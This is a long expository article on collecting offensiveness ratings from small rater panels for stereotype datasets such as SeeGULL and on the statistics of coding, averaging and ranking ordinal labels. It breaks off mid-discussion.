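# Scoring Offensiveness from a Few Raters: Averages, Cut-offs and Unsure Votes

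## How offensiveness ratings are collected from small panels

Offensiveness ratings are human judgements of how offensive a piece of language is. Researchers collect them to learn which words and stereotypes people find hurtful, and to test or filter what language models produce. In the usual procedure, a few people, most often three, read the same word, comment or chatbot reply, and each picks a label from an ordered list that runs from something like "not offensive" to "extremely offensive". The researchers then turn the labels into numbers and publish the average.

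An item is anything people rate for offensiveness, such as a word, a phrase, a comment, a stereotype or a model's output. Each person who labels an item is a rater, and an item's raters form its panel. The numbers that stand for their labels make up the item's rating profile, and the average of those numbers is its mean score. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of stereotypes, reports the profile (2, 1, −1) for the word "strict", where −1 means "not offensive" and 4 means "extremely offensive". One rater thought the word somewhat offensive as a description of a whole people, another thought it slightly offensive, and the third thought it not offensive. The mean score is two thirds.

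### Ordered labels and Likert scales

Labels like these form an ordinal scale, which means that their order is known but the distances between them are not. "Moderately offensive" is worse than "somewhat offensive", but the labels don't show how much worse. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner in second place may have beaten the runner in third by a tenth of a second or by a minute. Finishing times are on an interval scale, where equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the thing measured. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the distinction in 1946.

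Jha and colleagues, like many researchers, call their row of labels a Likert scale, after the social psychologist Rensis Likert. Likert himself used the name only for a set of questions about one subject, where a person's score is the sum of their answers. A questionnaire on exam nerves might include the statement "After taking a test/exam, I worry that I gave the wrong answers", an example from *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales*, along with other statements about exams. A careless answer to one statement has a limited effect on the total score.

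In an offensiveness panel, several people each answer a single question about a word, and the researcher averages across people rather than across questions. If one of them misreads the word, there is no second question that could reveal the mistake. The panel takes only its answer format from Likert, and even a long questionnaire in that format may fail to measure anything coherent. *If Gordon Allport was right* tested a personality questionnaire and found answers so inconsistent that summary scores could mislead.

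### How the SeeGULL datasets gathered their ratings

Jha and colleagues built SeeGULL because they considered older stereotype collections too small and too Western, and because those collections didn't measure how offensive each stereotype was. They prompted three large language models (PaLM, GPT-3 and T0) to produce pairs of an identity and an attribute, such as (Japanese, hardworking), which yielded 80,977 distinct candidates. They sent the most distinctive ones to human raters.

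For each pair, three raters living in the region concerned first judged whether it was a stereotype that exists in society, regardless of their own opinion of it. At least one rater answered yes for 7,750 pairs about nationalities.

Raters scored offensiveness in a separate task that showed them only the attribute. They judged how offensive the word would be as a generalisation of the form "Most id are attr", where "id" could be Australians, Mexicans or any other group. They chose between "not offensive", "slightly offensive", "somewhat offensive", "moderately offensive" and "extremely offensive", or answered "unsure" and gave a reason. The task description in the appendix explains only the two ends of the range. "Not offensive" covers neutral or positive words like "okay", and "extremely offensive" covers words that imply criminal behaviour. Raters had to infer from the order of the labels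 that "somewhat" ranks below "moderately".

The candidate stereotypes contained 12,171 different attributes, and three ratings for each would have meant more than 36,000 ratings. Jha and colleagues ranked the attributes by how many candidate stereotypes used them and sent only the top 1,800 to raters, which by their count covered about 85% of the dataset. They released the individual ratings along with the means, so readers can look up a profile such as (2, 1, −1).

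Jha and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where these raters lived. In the main text, they write that they recruited raters only in North America because the attributes were all in English. In the appendix, they write that the offensiveness raters were in India and were paid USD 8.22 an hour, the Indian rate. The appendix is more specific, but it could still be wrong.

The discrepancy matters because perceptions of offence vary substantially between regions, as *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) found by asking people in 21 countries about the same English comments. It matters more because SeeGULL's scores were then used to compare countries. In that comparison, stereotypes about Pakistan are the most offensive of all, and those about Indians are among the least offensive. Raters judged words without a fixed nationality, so they had little chance to mark a country up or down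 directly. But they could still differ from North Americans over how insulting it is to call a people poor or backward, and those differences would affect the score of every country that the models had linked with such words.

A year later, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 20 languages in *SeeGULL Multilingual*. Three of these (Bengali, Portuguese and Spanish) went to raters in two countries each, making 23 combinations of language and country. This time, PaLM 2 generated the candidate pairs. Raters checked 35,131 of them, and a pair entered the dataset if at least one of its three raters recognised a stereotype. The dataset contains 25,861 stereotypes about 1,190 identity groups, built from 7,159 unique attributes.

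For the offensiveness task, Bhutani and colleagues kept the panel of three and the same six answers. They matched raters to attributes by language and country more carefully than SeeGULL had. French attributes went to French speakers in France, Tamil ones to Tamil speakers in India, and Spanish ones to separate panels in Spain and Mexico. A vendor recruited the raters so that every panel had at least one person who did not identify as male. The raters saw only the answer labels, not the numbers assigned to them, which Bhutani and colleagues used to calculate the means.

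### From a word's score to a stereotype's score

In both datasets, the panel rates how offensive each attribute is, not each stereotype. The researchers then assign the attribute's mean score to every stereotype that contains it. Jha and colleagues call this "imputing" the ratings to the stereotypes. Bhutani and colleagues state explicitly that a stereotype's offensiveness score equals the mean rating of its attribute.

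The copying is visible in SeeGULL's published examples. "Strict" appears as a stereotype of both the Japanese and the Chinese, with the profile (2, 1, −1) each time. Both rows repeat the same three answers from one panel, so they are not independent evidence that raters find both stereotypes mildly offensive.

In the multilingual set, an average of 3.6 stereotypes share each attribute's ratings, which considerably reduces the amount of rating needed. If one panel of three rated each of the 7,159 attributes, the dataset would have 21,477 ratings, fewer than its number of scored stereotypes. Attributes that went to panels in two countries would raise the count somewhat. Because the ratings are shared, one odd panel on a common word can shift the scores of many stereotypes in the same direction.

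The method also assumes that a word is about equally offensive no matter whom it describes. This is plausible for "criminal", since the word itself is insulting, but less plausible for attributes that offend because of history or the particular group they are applied to. SeeGULL gives "love potatoes" the profile (−1, −1, −1), which seems right for a remark about people in general, but the score is then applied to a stereotype about the Irish. Jha and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their limitations. They note that "hardworking" sounds harmless when said of Asians, but becomes a problem when it is used to rank them against other groups, and that it is tied to a less flattering stereotype about social awkwardness. Raters who see only the word cannot take any of this into account, and adding more raters would not help.

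The copied scores are used mostly for comparisons. Jha and colleagues average them by country and by world region. Bhutani and colleagues also average them by country, and for each language they calculate the share of stereotypes whose mean score reaches "somewhat offensive". The scores can also help a developer decide which stereotypes a safeguard should catch first. They don't appear to be used in the test of language models that accompanies the multilingual set. For that test, Bhutani and colleagues drew 4,600 multiple-choice questions from the stereotypes as a whole, and the sample question they print is based on the word "orderly".

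### Why panels stay small

Money is the obvious reason panels are small. Jha and colleagues spent USD 23,100 on the first task, about whether a stereotype exists, at an average of USD 0.50 per pair. Those figures imply 46,200 paid units, several times the number of pairs in the dataset, so the USD 0.50 probably paid for one rater's answer rather than a whole panel's. At that price, collecting three ratings for each attribute in the multilingual set would cost about USD 10,700, compared with about USD 86,000 for 24 ratings each and USD 440,000 for 123. These sums are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the price comes from a different task and varies with local wages (hourly payouts ran from USD 8.22 in India to USD 28.35 in Australia).

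Suitable raters are also hard to find. Each rater for the multilingual set had to live in the right country and read both English and the target language well, and the project needed such people in 23 places. Bhutani and colleagues say that cost and the availability of raters kept them from covering more regions.

Panels are also small partly out of habit. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters, and the custom is older than the stereotype datasets. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology, for experiments in which people rated the output of competing systems on ordered labels, and found 117 comparisons in 41 papers. Three ratings per item was the most common design, used in 57% of experiments.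 Another 34% did not report the number of ratings per item, and 28% did not report the number of raters. If the 57% and 34% are shares of the same total, about six in seven of the experiments that gave a number of ratings per item used three.

The review mostly covered judgements of how good a generated text was, so it is not direct evidence about offensiveness data. It does give a sense of what was normal when the SeeGULL projects began. Both projects are well documented by that standard, since a reader can at least find out how many people contributed to each score.

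### Two datasets with larger panels

For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in eight world regions and asked each of them to label 40 English social-media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They gave half of the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" and let the other half use their own. They excluded anyone who failed any of five control questions, all of which were plainly inoffensive comments. Each of the 4,554 comments received labels from at least three people per region, or at least 24 in total.

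D3CODE's guaranteed panel within any one region is therefore no larger than SeeGULL's. But each comment has eight such panels, so researchers can compare regions across thousands of comments. Participants also filled in a questionnaire of 36 statements about their moral values, which Davani and colleagues condensed into a score for each of six values, such as care and loyalty. The questionnaire is a Likert scale in Likert's own sense because it combines answers to several statements, whereas D3CODE, like SeeGULL, measures offensiveness with a single question.

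For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, of varied ages, genders and ethnic groups, and had each of them judge all 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The raters judged safety more broadly, not only offensiveness. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and if a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

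| Collected by | Items | Number of items | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | English attributes | 1,800 | 3 |
| Bhutani and colleagues | Attributes in 20 languages | 7,159 | 3 |
| Davani and colleagues | English social-media comments | 4,554 | at least 24 |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 |

DICES-350 collected about twice as many rater-item pairs as the multilingual SeeGULL set, for a twentieth as many items. With so many raters per item, researchers can draw small panels from the full one and measure how much the result changes. The large panel also allowed strict quality checks. DICES-350 removed 19 of its 123 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label, and still had 104 ratings per conversation. On a panel of three, a single rater like those removed would contribute a third of the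 score.

The large panel's majority verdict differed from a trust-and-safety expert's label in 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the panel had called it safe.

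## Turning answer categories into numbers

To average a panel's answers, researchers must first give each label a numeric code. Jha and colleagues chose six codes for SeeGULL, and Bhutani and colleagues kept them for the multilingual set.

| Answer | Numeric code | Step up from the next milder label |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | −1 | – |
| Unsure | 0 | – |
| Slightly offensive | 1 | 2 |
| Somewhat offensive | 2 | 1 |
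| Moderately offensive | 3 | 1 |
| Extremely offensive | 4 | 1 |

The step from "not offensive" to "slightly offensive" is worth two points, or 40% of the range from −1 to 4, and every other step is worth one. In a panel of three, changing one rater's answer from "not" to "slightly" therefore raises the mean score by two thirds of a point, while changing it from "moderately" to "extremely" raises the mean by one third.

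Neither paper gives a reason for these values. The bottom step may be wide because "unsure" was placed at 0, so "not offensive" had to go below it. The line between harmless and hurtful words is arguably the most important one, which could justify a wider step but wouldn't explain why it should be worth exactly twice as much as the others. The raters' behaviour doesn't justify the values either. Raters for the multilingual set never saw the numbers, so they can't have chosen labels to fit them, and Jha and colleagues don't mention whether their raters saw them.

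Praise and neutral words both get −1, so a negative score doesn't mean raters took a word as a compliment. An average score of 0 doesn't mean a word is neutral, either. SeeGULL contains the profile (−1, −1, 2), which averages 0 because two raters saw no offence and one found the phrase somewhat offensive.

### Equal steps and other codings

Most researchers who turn labels into numbers use consecutive integers. Sönning (2024), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, reports that a review of 4,441 publications from 16 linguistics journals found only one that used custom values. SeeGULL's codes are unusual by that standard, although Jha and colleagues don't present them as a deliberate departure from it.

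D3CODE, the 21-country dataset, uses a five-point scale with no "unsure" option in the middle. *POPQUORN*, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens published in 2023 to study how raters' backgrounds affect their labels, also uses a five-point scale for offensiveness. Numbering five labels from 1 to 5 makes every step equal, so the step from "not" to "slightly" counts as much as the step from "moderately" to "extremely".

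Adding the same amount to every code, or multiplying every code by the same positive number, changes the mean scores but not the ranking of items, so it makes no difference to the ranking whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. Any cut-off has to be adjusted in the same way as the codes. No such adjustment can turn SeeGULL's codes into 1 to 5, because the relative sizes of the steps differ between the two scales.

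Shorter scales also require choosing a number for each answer. For *Social Bias Frames* (2020), Sap, Gabriel and colleagues asked raters whether a social-media post could be offensive to anyone, with the answers "yes", "maybe" and "no". Their released data codes these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. A rater might say "maybe" because the post is mildly offensive or because its meaning is unclear, but both cases are coded as 0.5.

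### A tie that depends on the codes

Two of the profiles that Jha and colleagues publish show how much the spacing can matter. One panel split between "not" (−1), "somewhat" (2) and "extremely" (4) offensive. The other agreed more closely, with two votes for "slightly" (1) and one for "moderately" (3). Both have a mean score of 1.67, which the paper prints as 1.66.

Suppose the raters gave exactly the same answers, but the researchers had chosen a different number for "not offensive" and left the other codes alone:

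| Code for "not offensive" | Mean for not, somewhat, extremely | Mean for slightly, slightly, moderately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| −1 (SeeGULL) | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| −2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Changing the code from 0 to −2 makes the word that divided its panel the less offensive of the two instead of the more offensive, even though the words and raters are the same.

A little algebra shows where the tie comes from. Write *n*, *s*, *w*, *m* and *x* for the codes of "not", "slightly", "somewhat", "moderately" and "extremely". The divided panel's codes add up to *n* + *w* + *x*, and the other panel's add up to 2*s* + *m*. Subtracting one total from the other gives

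(*w* − *s*) + (*x* − *m*) − (*s* − *n*).

So the divided panel's word scores higher whenever the steps from "slightly" to "somewhat" and from "moderately" to "extremely" add up to more than the step from "not" to "slightly". Under SeeGULL's codes, the two upper steps add up to 2 and the bottom step is also 2, so the scores are equal. With labels numbered 1 to 5, the upper steps still add up to 2 but the bottom step is only 1, so the divided panel's word scores higher, at 3.00 against 2.67.

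Choosing a number for each answer means deciding how much one person's "not offensive" should offset another's "extremely offensive". That decision is partly a judgement about whose reaction should count, which no one can make from the answers alone.

### Rankings that hold under every coding

Some comparisons come out the same under any codes that keep the categories in order. SeeGULL also contains the profile (1, 3, 3), with a mean score of 2.33. It differs from (1, 1, 3) only in its middle rating, which is "moderately" instead of "slightly". As long as "moderately" gets a larger number than "slightly", (1, 3, 3) has the higher mean.

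The profiles of any two panels of equal size can be compared position by position once each is sorted from lowest to highest. If one profile's ratings are nowhere lower than the other's and somewhere higher, its mean is higher under every increasing coding (one that gives a worse label a larger number). Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. Without it, at least one increasing coding produces a tie or the opposite order.

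One half of the rule follows from addition. If every rating in one sorted profile is at least as high as the rating in the same position in another, and at least one is higher, the first profile has a higher total, whatever numeric codes the categories are given.

For the other half, suppose the profile is lower than its rival at some position. We can choose codes that are nearly 0 for the profile's label at that position and all milder labels, and nearly 1 for all worse labels, with tiny differences within each group to keep the codes increasing. The mean score is then almost exactly the share of raters who chose one of the worse labels, and the rival has at least one more such rater. The rival therefore scores higher under this coding, even if it scores lower under the published one.

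The divided panel, (−1, 2, 4), has a lower first rating than (1, 1, 3) but higher second and third ratings, so neither panel ranks higher under every coding. A coding with a large gap below "slightly" ranks (1, 1, 3) higher, and one with a large gap below "extremely" ranks (−1, 2, 4) higher.

Three raters choosing from five labels can produce 35 different profiles if the order of the raters is ignored, and these form 595 pairs. One profile dominates the other in 455 of the pairs. In the remaining 140, nearly a quarter, the ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the labels.

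The share in real data may be quite different, because raters don't use all profiles equally often. Jha and colleagues report 2,995 stereotypes with a score of −1 and 108 with a score of 4. A score of −1 is possible only if all three raters chose "not offensive", and a score of 4 only if all three chose "extremely offensive". These items stay at the bottom and top of the ranking under any coding. The codes affect the ranking of the items in between, where raters disagreed or chose the middle labels.

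Averages for whole countries are more sensitive to the choice of numbers, since they mix all kinds of profiles. Changing "not offensive" from −1 to 0 would raise a country's average by the share of its ratings that were "not offensive". Bhutani and colleagues list Algeria at 0.33 and Israel at 0.32, so the change would close the gap if Israel's share were one percentage point larger than Algeria's. A researcher can check whether a ranking of two countries holds under every coding by comparing their shares of ratings at or above each label. The higher-ranked country's share must be at least as large as the other's at every label.

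### Measured distances between labels

Researchers can ask people how far apart the labels are instead of choosing the distances themselves. *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales* (Mohler, Smith and Harkness, 1998) describes three ways to do this. People can rank the labels, which shows their order but not the distances between them. They can place each label on a numerical scale, usually with 10 to 21 points. Or they can judge each label as a ratio to a reference term, though about 15% of an average population can't do this reliably.

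Older research looked for a law that would explain the distances. *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, a 1955 report from the Educational Testing Service, proposed that some words multiply the psychological value of the words they modify. Cliff (1959) named a paper after this idea, *Adverbs as Multipliers*. On this account, "slightly" would reduce the force of "offensive" by some factor, and "extremely" would increase it. If the factors were the same for every adjective, researchers could measure the adverbs once and use the results for "offensive", "painful" or "important". "Not offensive" would still need its own measurement, because "not" removes the quality instead of adjusting its strength.

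Sönning averaged the results of three studies in which people placed adverbs on an 11-point scale, including a 2007 report by Bernd Rohrmann on verbal qualifiers. On a range from 0 to 10, "not" averaged 0.4, "slightly" 2.4, "somewhat" 3.5 and "very much" 8.7. The step from "not" to "slightly" is 2.0, and the step from "slightly" to "somewhat" is 1.1. The ratio between these steps is close to the two-to-one ratio in SeeGULL's codes, though this may be a coincidence.

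Two other studies measured all five terms that SeeGULL's scale needs, and their results differ on the bottom step. In *Evaluating Qualifiers in Rating Scales*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Earp, Fox and Kaplan (2019) asked online participants to mark "how much" each term meant on a slider from 0 to 100. Nearly 400 people rated each term, and the medians were 0 for "not at all", 18 for "slightly", 42 for "somewhat", 51.5 for "moderately" and 95 for "extremely".

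Casper (2013), in *Constructing Equal Distance Response Anchors*, had 301 business students rank phrases such as "slightly like me" and converted the ranks into scale values. These ran from 2.4 for "not at all like me" through 4.3, 4.6 and 5.0 to 6.9 for "extremely like me". Stretching both sets of results to run from −1 to 4 makes them comparable with SeeGULL's codes:

| Label | SeeGULL code | Five equal steps | Earp and colleagues, stretched | Casper, stretched |
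|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not / not at all | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Slightly | 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1.11 |
| Somewhat | 2 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| Moderately | 3 | 2.75 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| Extremely | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Casper's "slightly" is close to SeeGULL's 1, and the slider study's "slightly" is a full point lower. The slider result probably deserves more weight, because Casper's distances are derived from ranks and so depend on which other phrases are in the list. Casper's students ranked twelve phrases, and two of them ("to no extent like me" and "neither like me nor unlike me") were ranked between "not at all" and "slightly". That would push "not at all" and "slightly" apart even if people thought they were close in meaning.

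The slider study and Casper's both put "somewhat" and "moderately" close together and leave a large gap between "moderately" and "extremely". That gap takes up 46% of the range in the slider study and 42% in Casper's, but only 20% in SeeGULL. If SeeGULL's raters use "extremely offensive" in the same way as the raters in those two studies, its codes give too little weight to the strongest label. Numbering the labels 1 to 5 would be only slightly better, because the gap would take up 25% of the range.

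The difference is large enough to reverse published rankings. SeeGULL ranks the profile (1, 3, 3), at 2.33, above (−1, 3, 4), at 2.00. With the slider medians as codes, (1, 3, 3) averages 40.3 and (−1, 3, 4) averages 48.8, so the word that one rater found extremely offensive now ranks above the word that no rater placed higher than "moderately". The profiles (−1, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 3), which tie in SeeGULL, now average 45.7 and 29.2.

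It would still be rash to replace SeeGULL's codes with the slider medians. Earp and colleagues compared their results with answers from seven earlier surveys and found that the medians didn't reliably predict which scales would spread people's answers well and which would do badly. They suggest that the meaning of a label may depend on the labels beside it, the subject of the question and the people who answer. Nobody in their study or Casper's judged the phrase "extremely offensive", so the numbers are better for testing whether a ranking is fragile than for correcting it.

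Studies of other subjects suggest that the test is worth running. Sönning (2024), in *Ordinal response scales*, presents a case study of the pronoun "yous(e)" in two varieties of English, where using measured label values can change the statistical conclusions. Casper, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales*, found consistently weaker correlations when the labels were unequally spaced. They studied questionnaires with several questions, so the size of the effect may be different for offensiveness panels.

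A designer can also plan for unequal distances between labels from the start. The linguist Serge Sharoff, whose paper is the only one with custom values in Sönning's account, asked raters how strongly a text belonged to a genre. Sharoff coded the four answers 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, deliberately leaving a wider gap below the top label. When Sönning compared these codes with the measured adverbs, the evidence supported the wide top step and would have justified an even wider one. Unlike the SeeGULL papers, Sharoff's gives a reason for the spacing. Cumulative link models instead estimate the boundaries between labels from the ratings themselves.

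### "Somewhat", "moderately" and translation

All these calculations treat "moderately" as worse than "somewhat". People agree on average, with median ratings of 51.5 for "moderately" and 42 for "somewhat" in the slider study. Casper's students also ranked "moderately" higher.

But individual people's answers overlap a great deal. The standard deviation was 17.7 points for "somewhat" and 14.4 for "moderately", both larger than the 9.5-point gap between the medians. If the placements were roughly normally distributed around those medians, a randomly chosen person's "somewhat" would be higher than another's "moderately" about a third of the time. RWS (2024), a translation company, lists both words among the 11 response options, out of 57, whose positions on severity scales overlap.

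A rater who sees all the labels in a column can work out the intended order from their positions. This keeps one person's answers in order, but it doesn't make two people's answers equivalent. One rater may use "somewhat offensive" for a word that another, equally bothered by it, would call "moderately offensive". *Interpretation of verbal descriptors for response options* (2016) links how people read "somewhat" to their age and education. In a panel of three, one such difference moves the mean score by a third of a point.

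Translation adds another source of variation. Mohler and colleagues asked 117 adults in the United States and 221 in Germany to rate response labels expressing agreement, importance and support from 0 to 20. Most translated pairs worked well, but people in the two countries sometimes gave different scores even to well-matched expressions, and they differed in how much of the scale they used. A lower German score could therefore mean that the German phrase is weaker, or only that Germans were using the numbers differently.

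In *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups* (1960), Cliff extended the study of adverbs to other countries and concluded that the method might help explore similarities and differences between languages. In *Designing Rating Scales for Equidistance* (2024), Tschauko, Breitsohl and colleagues set out to repeat the 2020 study of response labels with American and German-speaking samples. They aim to show that choosing labels that are equally far apart in meaning also makes answers more comparable across languages.

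The raters in Bhutani and colleagues' study were all bilingual. The paper prints the labels in English, with an instruction to "consider similar terms" in the other language when applying the examples, but doesn't make clear whether raters also saw the labels in translation. If they saw only English, Tamil and Italian speakers had to distinguish "somewhat" from "moderately" in a second language. If they saw translations, the distances between the labels could have differed between languages. Either way, "somewhat offensive" gets a 2 in every language, and no measurement shows that it marks the same degree of offence in each.

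## Averaging the panel's ratings

SeeGULL's codes are whole numbers from −1 to 4, so a panel's three codes add up to a whole number from −3 to 12. An item can therefore have only 16 different mean scores, spaced a third of a point apart.

### 56 profiles and 16 means

The answers vary much more than the scores. Three raters choosing among six answers (the five labels and "unsure") can produce 56 different profiles, ignoring the order of the raters. All three agree in 6 of these, exactly two agree in 30, and all three differ in 20. The profiles crowd into the middle of the range:

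| Mean score | Profiles with that mean |
|---|---|
| −1, −0.67, 3.67 or 4 | 1 each |
| −0.33 or 3.33 | 2 each |
| 0 or 3 | 3 each |
| 0.33 or 2.67 | 4 each |
| 0.67 or 2.33 | 5 each |
| 1, 1.33, 1.67 or 2 | 6 each |

The panel's individual ratings can be worked out only from the four means in the first row. For instance, a score of 3.67 must come from (3, 4, 4), but a score of 2.00 could come from (2, 2, 2), (1, 2, 3), (1, 1, 4), (0, 3, 3), (0, 2, 4) or (−1, 3, 4). A panel that answers (2, 2, 2) agrees completely, while one that answers (−1, 3, 4) includes one person who saw no offence at all and another who chose the strongest label.

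A mean can also equal the code for an answer that nobody gave. The profile (−1, −1, 2) has a mean of 0, the same as three "unsure" votes.

Bhutani and colleagues print only the mean for their examples. The French word "belliqueux" (warlike) scores 2.33, which could come from five combinations of the three raters' codes, from (2, 2, 3) to (−1, 4, 4). Adding the standard deviation would rule out some combinations but wouldn't always leave just one, since (1, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 3) have the same mean and standard deviation. Printing the three codes themselves would remove the ambiguity and take up no more room than the two statistics.

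### The median and the most common label

Researchers who don't want to average can take the median, which is the middle rating once the three are in order, or the most common label. Some of SeeGULL's published profiles show how the results differ:

| Profile | Mean score | Median | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 2) | 0.00 | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| (−1, 1, 2) | 0.67 | Slightly | None |
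| (1, 1, 3) | 1.67 | Slightly | Slightly |
| (−1, 2, 4) | 1.67 | Somewhat | None |
| (−1, 3, 4) | 2.00 | Moderately | None |
| (1, 3, 3) | 2.33 | Moderately | Moderately |

In a panel of three, the most common label is also the median when two raters agree, because one of the two must be in the middle. If all three choose different labels, there is still a median but no most common label. The researcher then has to discard the item, ask a fourth person or invent a tie-breaking rule. Discarding the item takes the least work, but it removes some of the words that people disagree about most.

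The median's main advantage is that the middle rater's label stays the same whatever numbers are assigned to the labels, as long as the numbers keep the labels in order.

A drawback of the median is that it can hide a lone rater's view. The profiles (−1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 4) both have the median "not offensive", even though one person in the second panel found the word extremely offensive. Their means are −1 and 0.67. Ignoring the dissenter is reasonable if that person misread the task, but it is a serious loss if they were the only panel member who had ever had the word used against them.

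The median is also too coarse for detailed rankings. If Bhutani and colleagues had used it for their 7,159 attributes, more than a thousand attributes, on average, would have shared each of the six possible answers. The median can even rank two profiles in the opposite order from the mean. The profile (2, 2, 4) has a higher mean than (1, 3, 3) (2.67 against 2.33) but a lower median.

### From items to countries

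Bhutani and colleagues average a second time to compare countries. They group the stereotypes about nationalities by country, across all languages, and average their mean scores, leaving out countries with fewer than 30 stereotypes. Albania has the highest average, 2.09 from 33 stereotypes, followed by Rwanda with 1.99 from 46. Singapore has the lowest, −0.94 from 138, just below Canada's −0.91 from 63.

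Every panel has three members, so averaging the means gives the same result as averaging all the ratings. Albania's figure therefore averages 99 ratings and Singapore's 414, with some ratings counted more than once where stereotypes share an attribute.

For Albania to average 2.09, at least 52% of the ratings must have been "slightly offensive" or worse, and the share could be that low only if all of those ratings used the strongest label and all the others were "unsure". Singapore's average of −0.94 means that at most about 3% of its ratings were "slightly offensive" or worse. The words that PaLM 2 linked with Albanians, and that at least one rater recognised as a stereotype, were clearly more offensive to their panels than the words linked with Singaporeans.

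But a country's average doesn't describe a typical stereotype. Albania's 2.09 could come from 30 stereotypes with a score of 2 and three with a score of 3. It could also come from 20 stereotypes that every rater called extremely offensive, 12 that every rater called harmless, and one with a score of 1. Even with Singapore's very low average, all three raters could have found one of its stereotypes extremely offensive.

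Small differences between countries' averages mean little. If the dataset contained two more stereotypes about Albanians, both harmless, Albania's average would fall to 1.91 and Rwanda would rank first. A change of this size is easy to imagine, because whether a stereotype enters the dataset depends on what the language model happened to generate and on whether one person in three recognised it. Pakistan, which has the most offensive stereotypes of any country in the English SeeGULL, ranks only sixteenth in the multilingual set, with an average of 0.41.

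The mix of languages may also affect the ranking. About 22% of the Italian and Swahili stereotypes have a mean score of 2 or more, compared with under 4% in Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. A country that appears mostly in the Italian data could look worse than one that appears mostly in the Hindi data, even if the words were equally harsh. This may partly explain Nepal's average of −0.85, from 321 stereotypes, if many of them came from Indian panels. Comparing countries within one language would remove the problem but leave fewer stereotypes per country.

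The two averages also don't show how disliked a nationality is or how often people repeat the insults. A stereotype that one rater recognised has the same weight as one that all three recognised.

### The case against averaging ordinal ratings

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether averaging ordinal answers is legitimate, though most of them do it. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the labels as ordinary numbers.

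Practice is more mixed in research on human–computer interaction. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) examined 94 papers from the field's main 2024 conference and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests assumed known distances between labels. Of those 319, 154 were "non-parametric" tests, which are often considered safe for ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, does not assume a bell curve, but it does assume known distances because it begins by subtracting one rating from another.

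Liddell and Kruschke argue that treating labels as numbers can lead a researcher to find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get its direction wrong. They assume that each person's reaction has some strength on a continuous scale, and that the person chooses a label according to the boundaries that strength falls between. Errors arise when the average of the numbers is a misleading measure of the average reaction.

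A constructed example shows how this can happen even when the labels are evenly spaced. Suppose that very large panels rate four words from 1 ("not offensive") to 5 ("extremely offensive"), and that the boundaries between the labels lie at strengths of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Reactions to each word follow a bell curve:

| Word | Average reaction | Standard deviation of reactions | Average of the codes |
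|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.03 |
| C | 1.80 | 0.5 | 1.81 |
| D | 2.03 | 0.5 | 2.03 |

Words A and B provoke the same average reaction, but their average codes differ by half a point. B and D have the same average code even though they provoke different average reactions, and C scores lower than B even though it provokes a stronger average reaction.

All three errors come from the bottom of the scale. People react to B in very different ways. Those who object strongly can choose 4 or 5, but those who find it completely harmless can't go below 1, so nothing offsets the high ratings. SeeGULL is prone to this problem because so many of its stereotypes have the lowest possible score.

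In a tutorial on ordinal regression, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list unequal variation, uneven distances between labels and lopsided distributions of answers among the causes of such errors. They add that averaging the answers to several questions doesn't remove the errors.

The reversal also occurs in real data. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, compares the star ratings of two films. In a t test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, one film is significantly ahead by 0.14 standard deviations. In an ordinal model, which estimates the boundaries between the labels, the same film is significantly behind by 0.20. The slides describe the pair as cherry-picked.

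*Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), a blog post by Kruschke, checks whether such conflicts come from comparing a traditional test with a Bayesian model. It analyzes a set of film ratings as metric and as ordinal, using the same Bayesian structure for both. The conclusions are the same as with the traditional test, and the ordinal model fits the data much better.

### When the average reaction misleads

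These reversals count as errors only if the average reaction is the right thing to measure. In the comments on *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a post about another pair of films, a reader doubted that it was. The reader said the second film's ratings looked like the first's with some one-star ratings moved up to four stars, yet the ordinal model gave the second film the lower average. Kruschke replied that there were many reasons not to judge quality by that average alone, including that the variation in ratings was also informative and that the reviewers had selected themselves.

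The reader's objection matters even more for offensiveness. In another example with the same boundaries as above, reactions to word E average 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and reactions to word F average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. About 65% of raters would call E "not offensive" and 13% would call it "extremely offensive". For F, 69% would choose "not offensive" and almost nobody would choose "extremely offensive".

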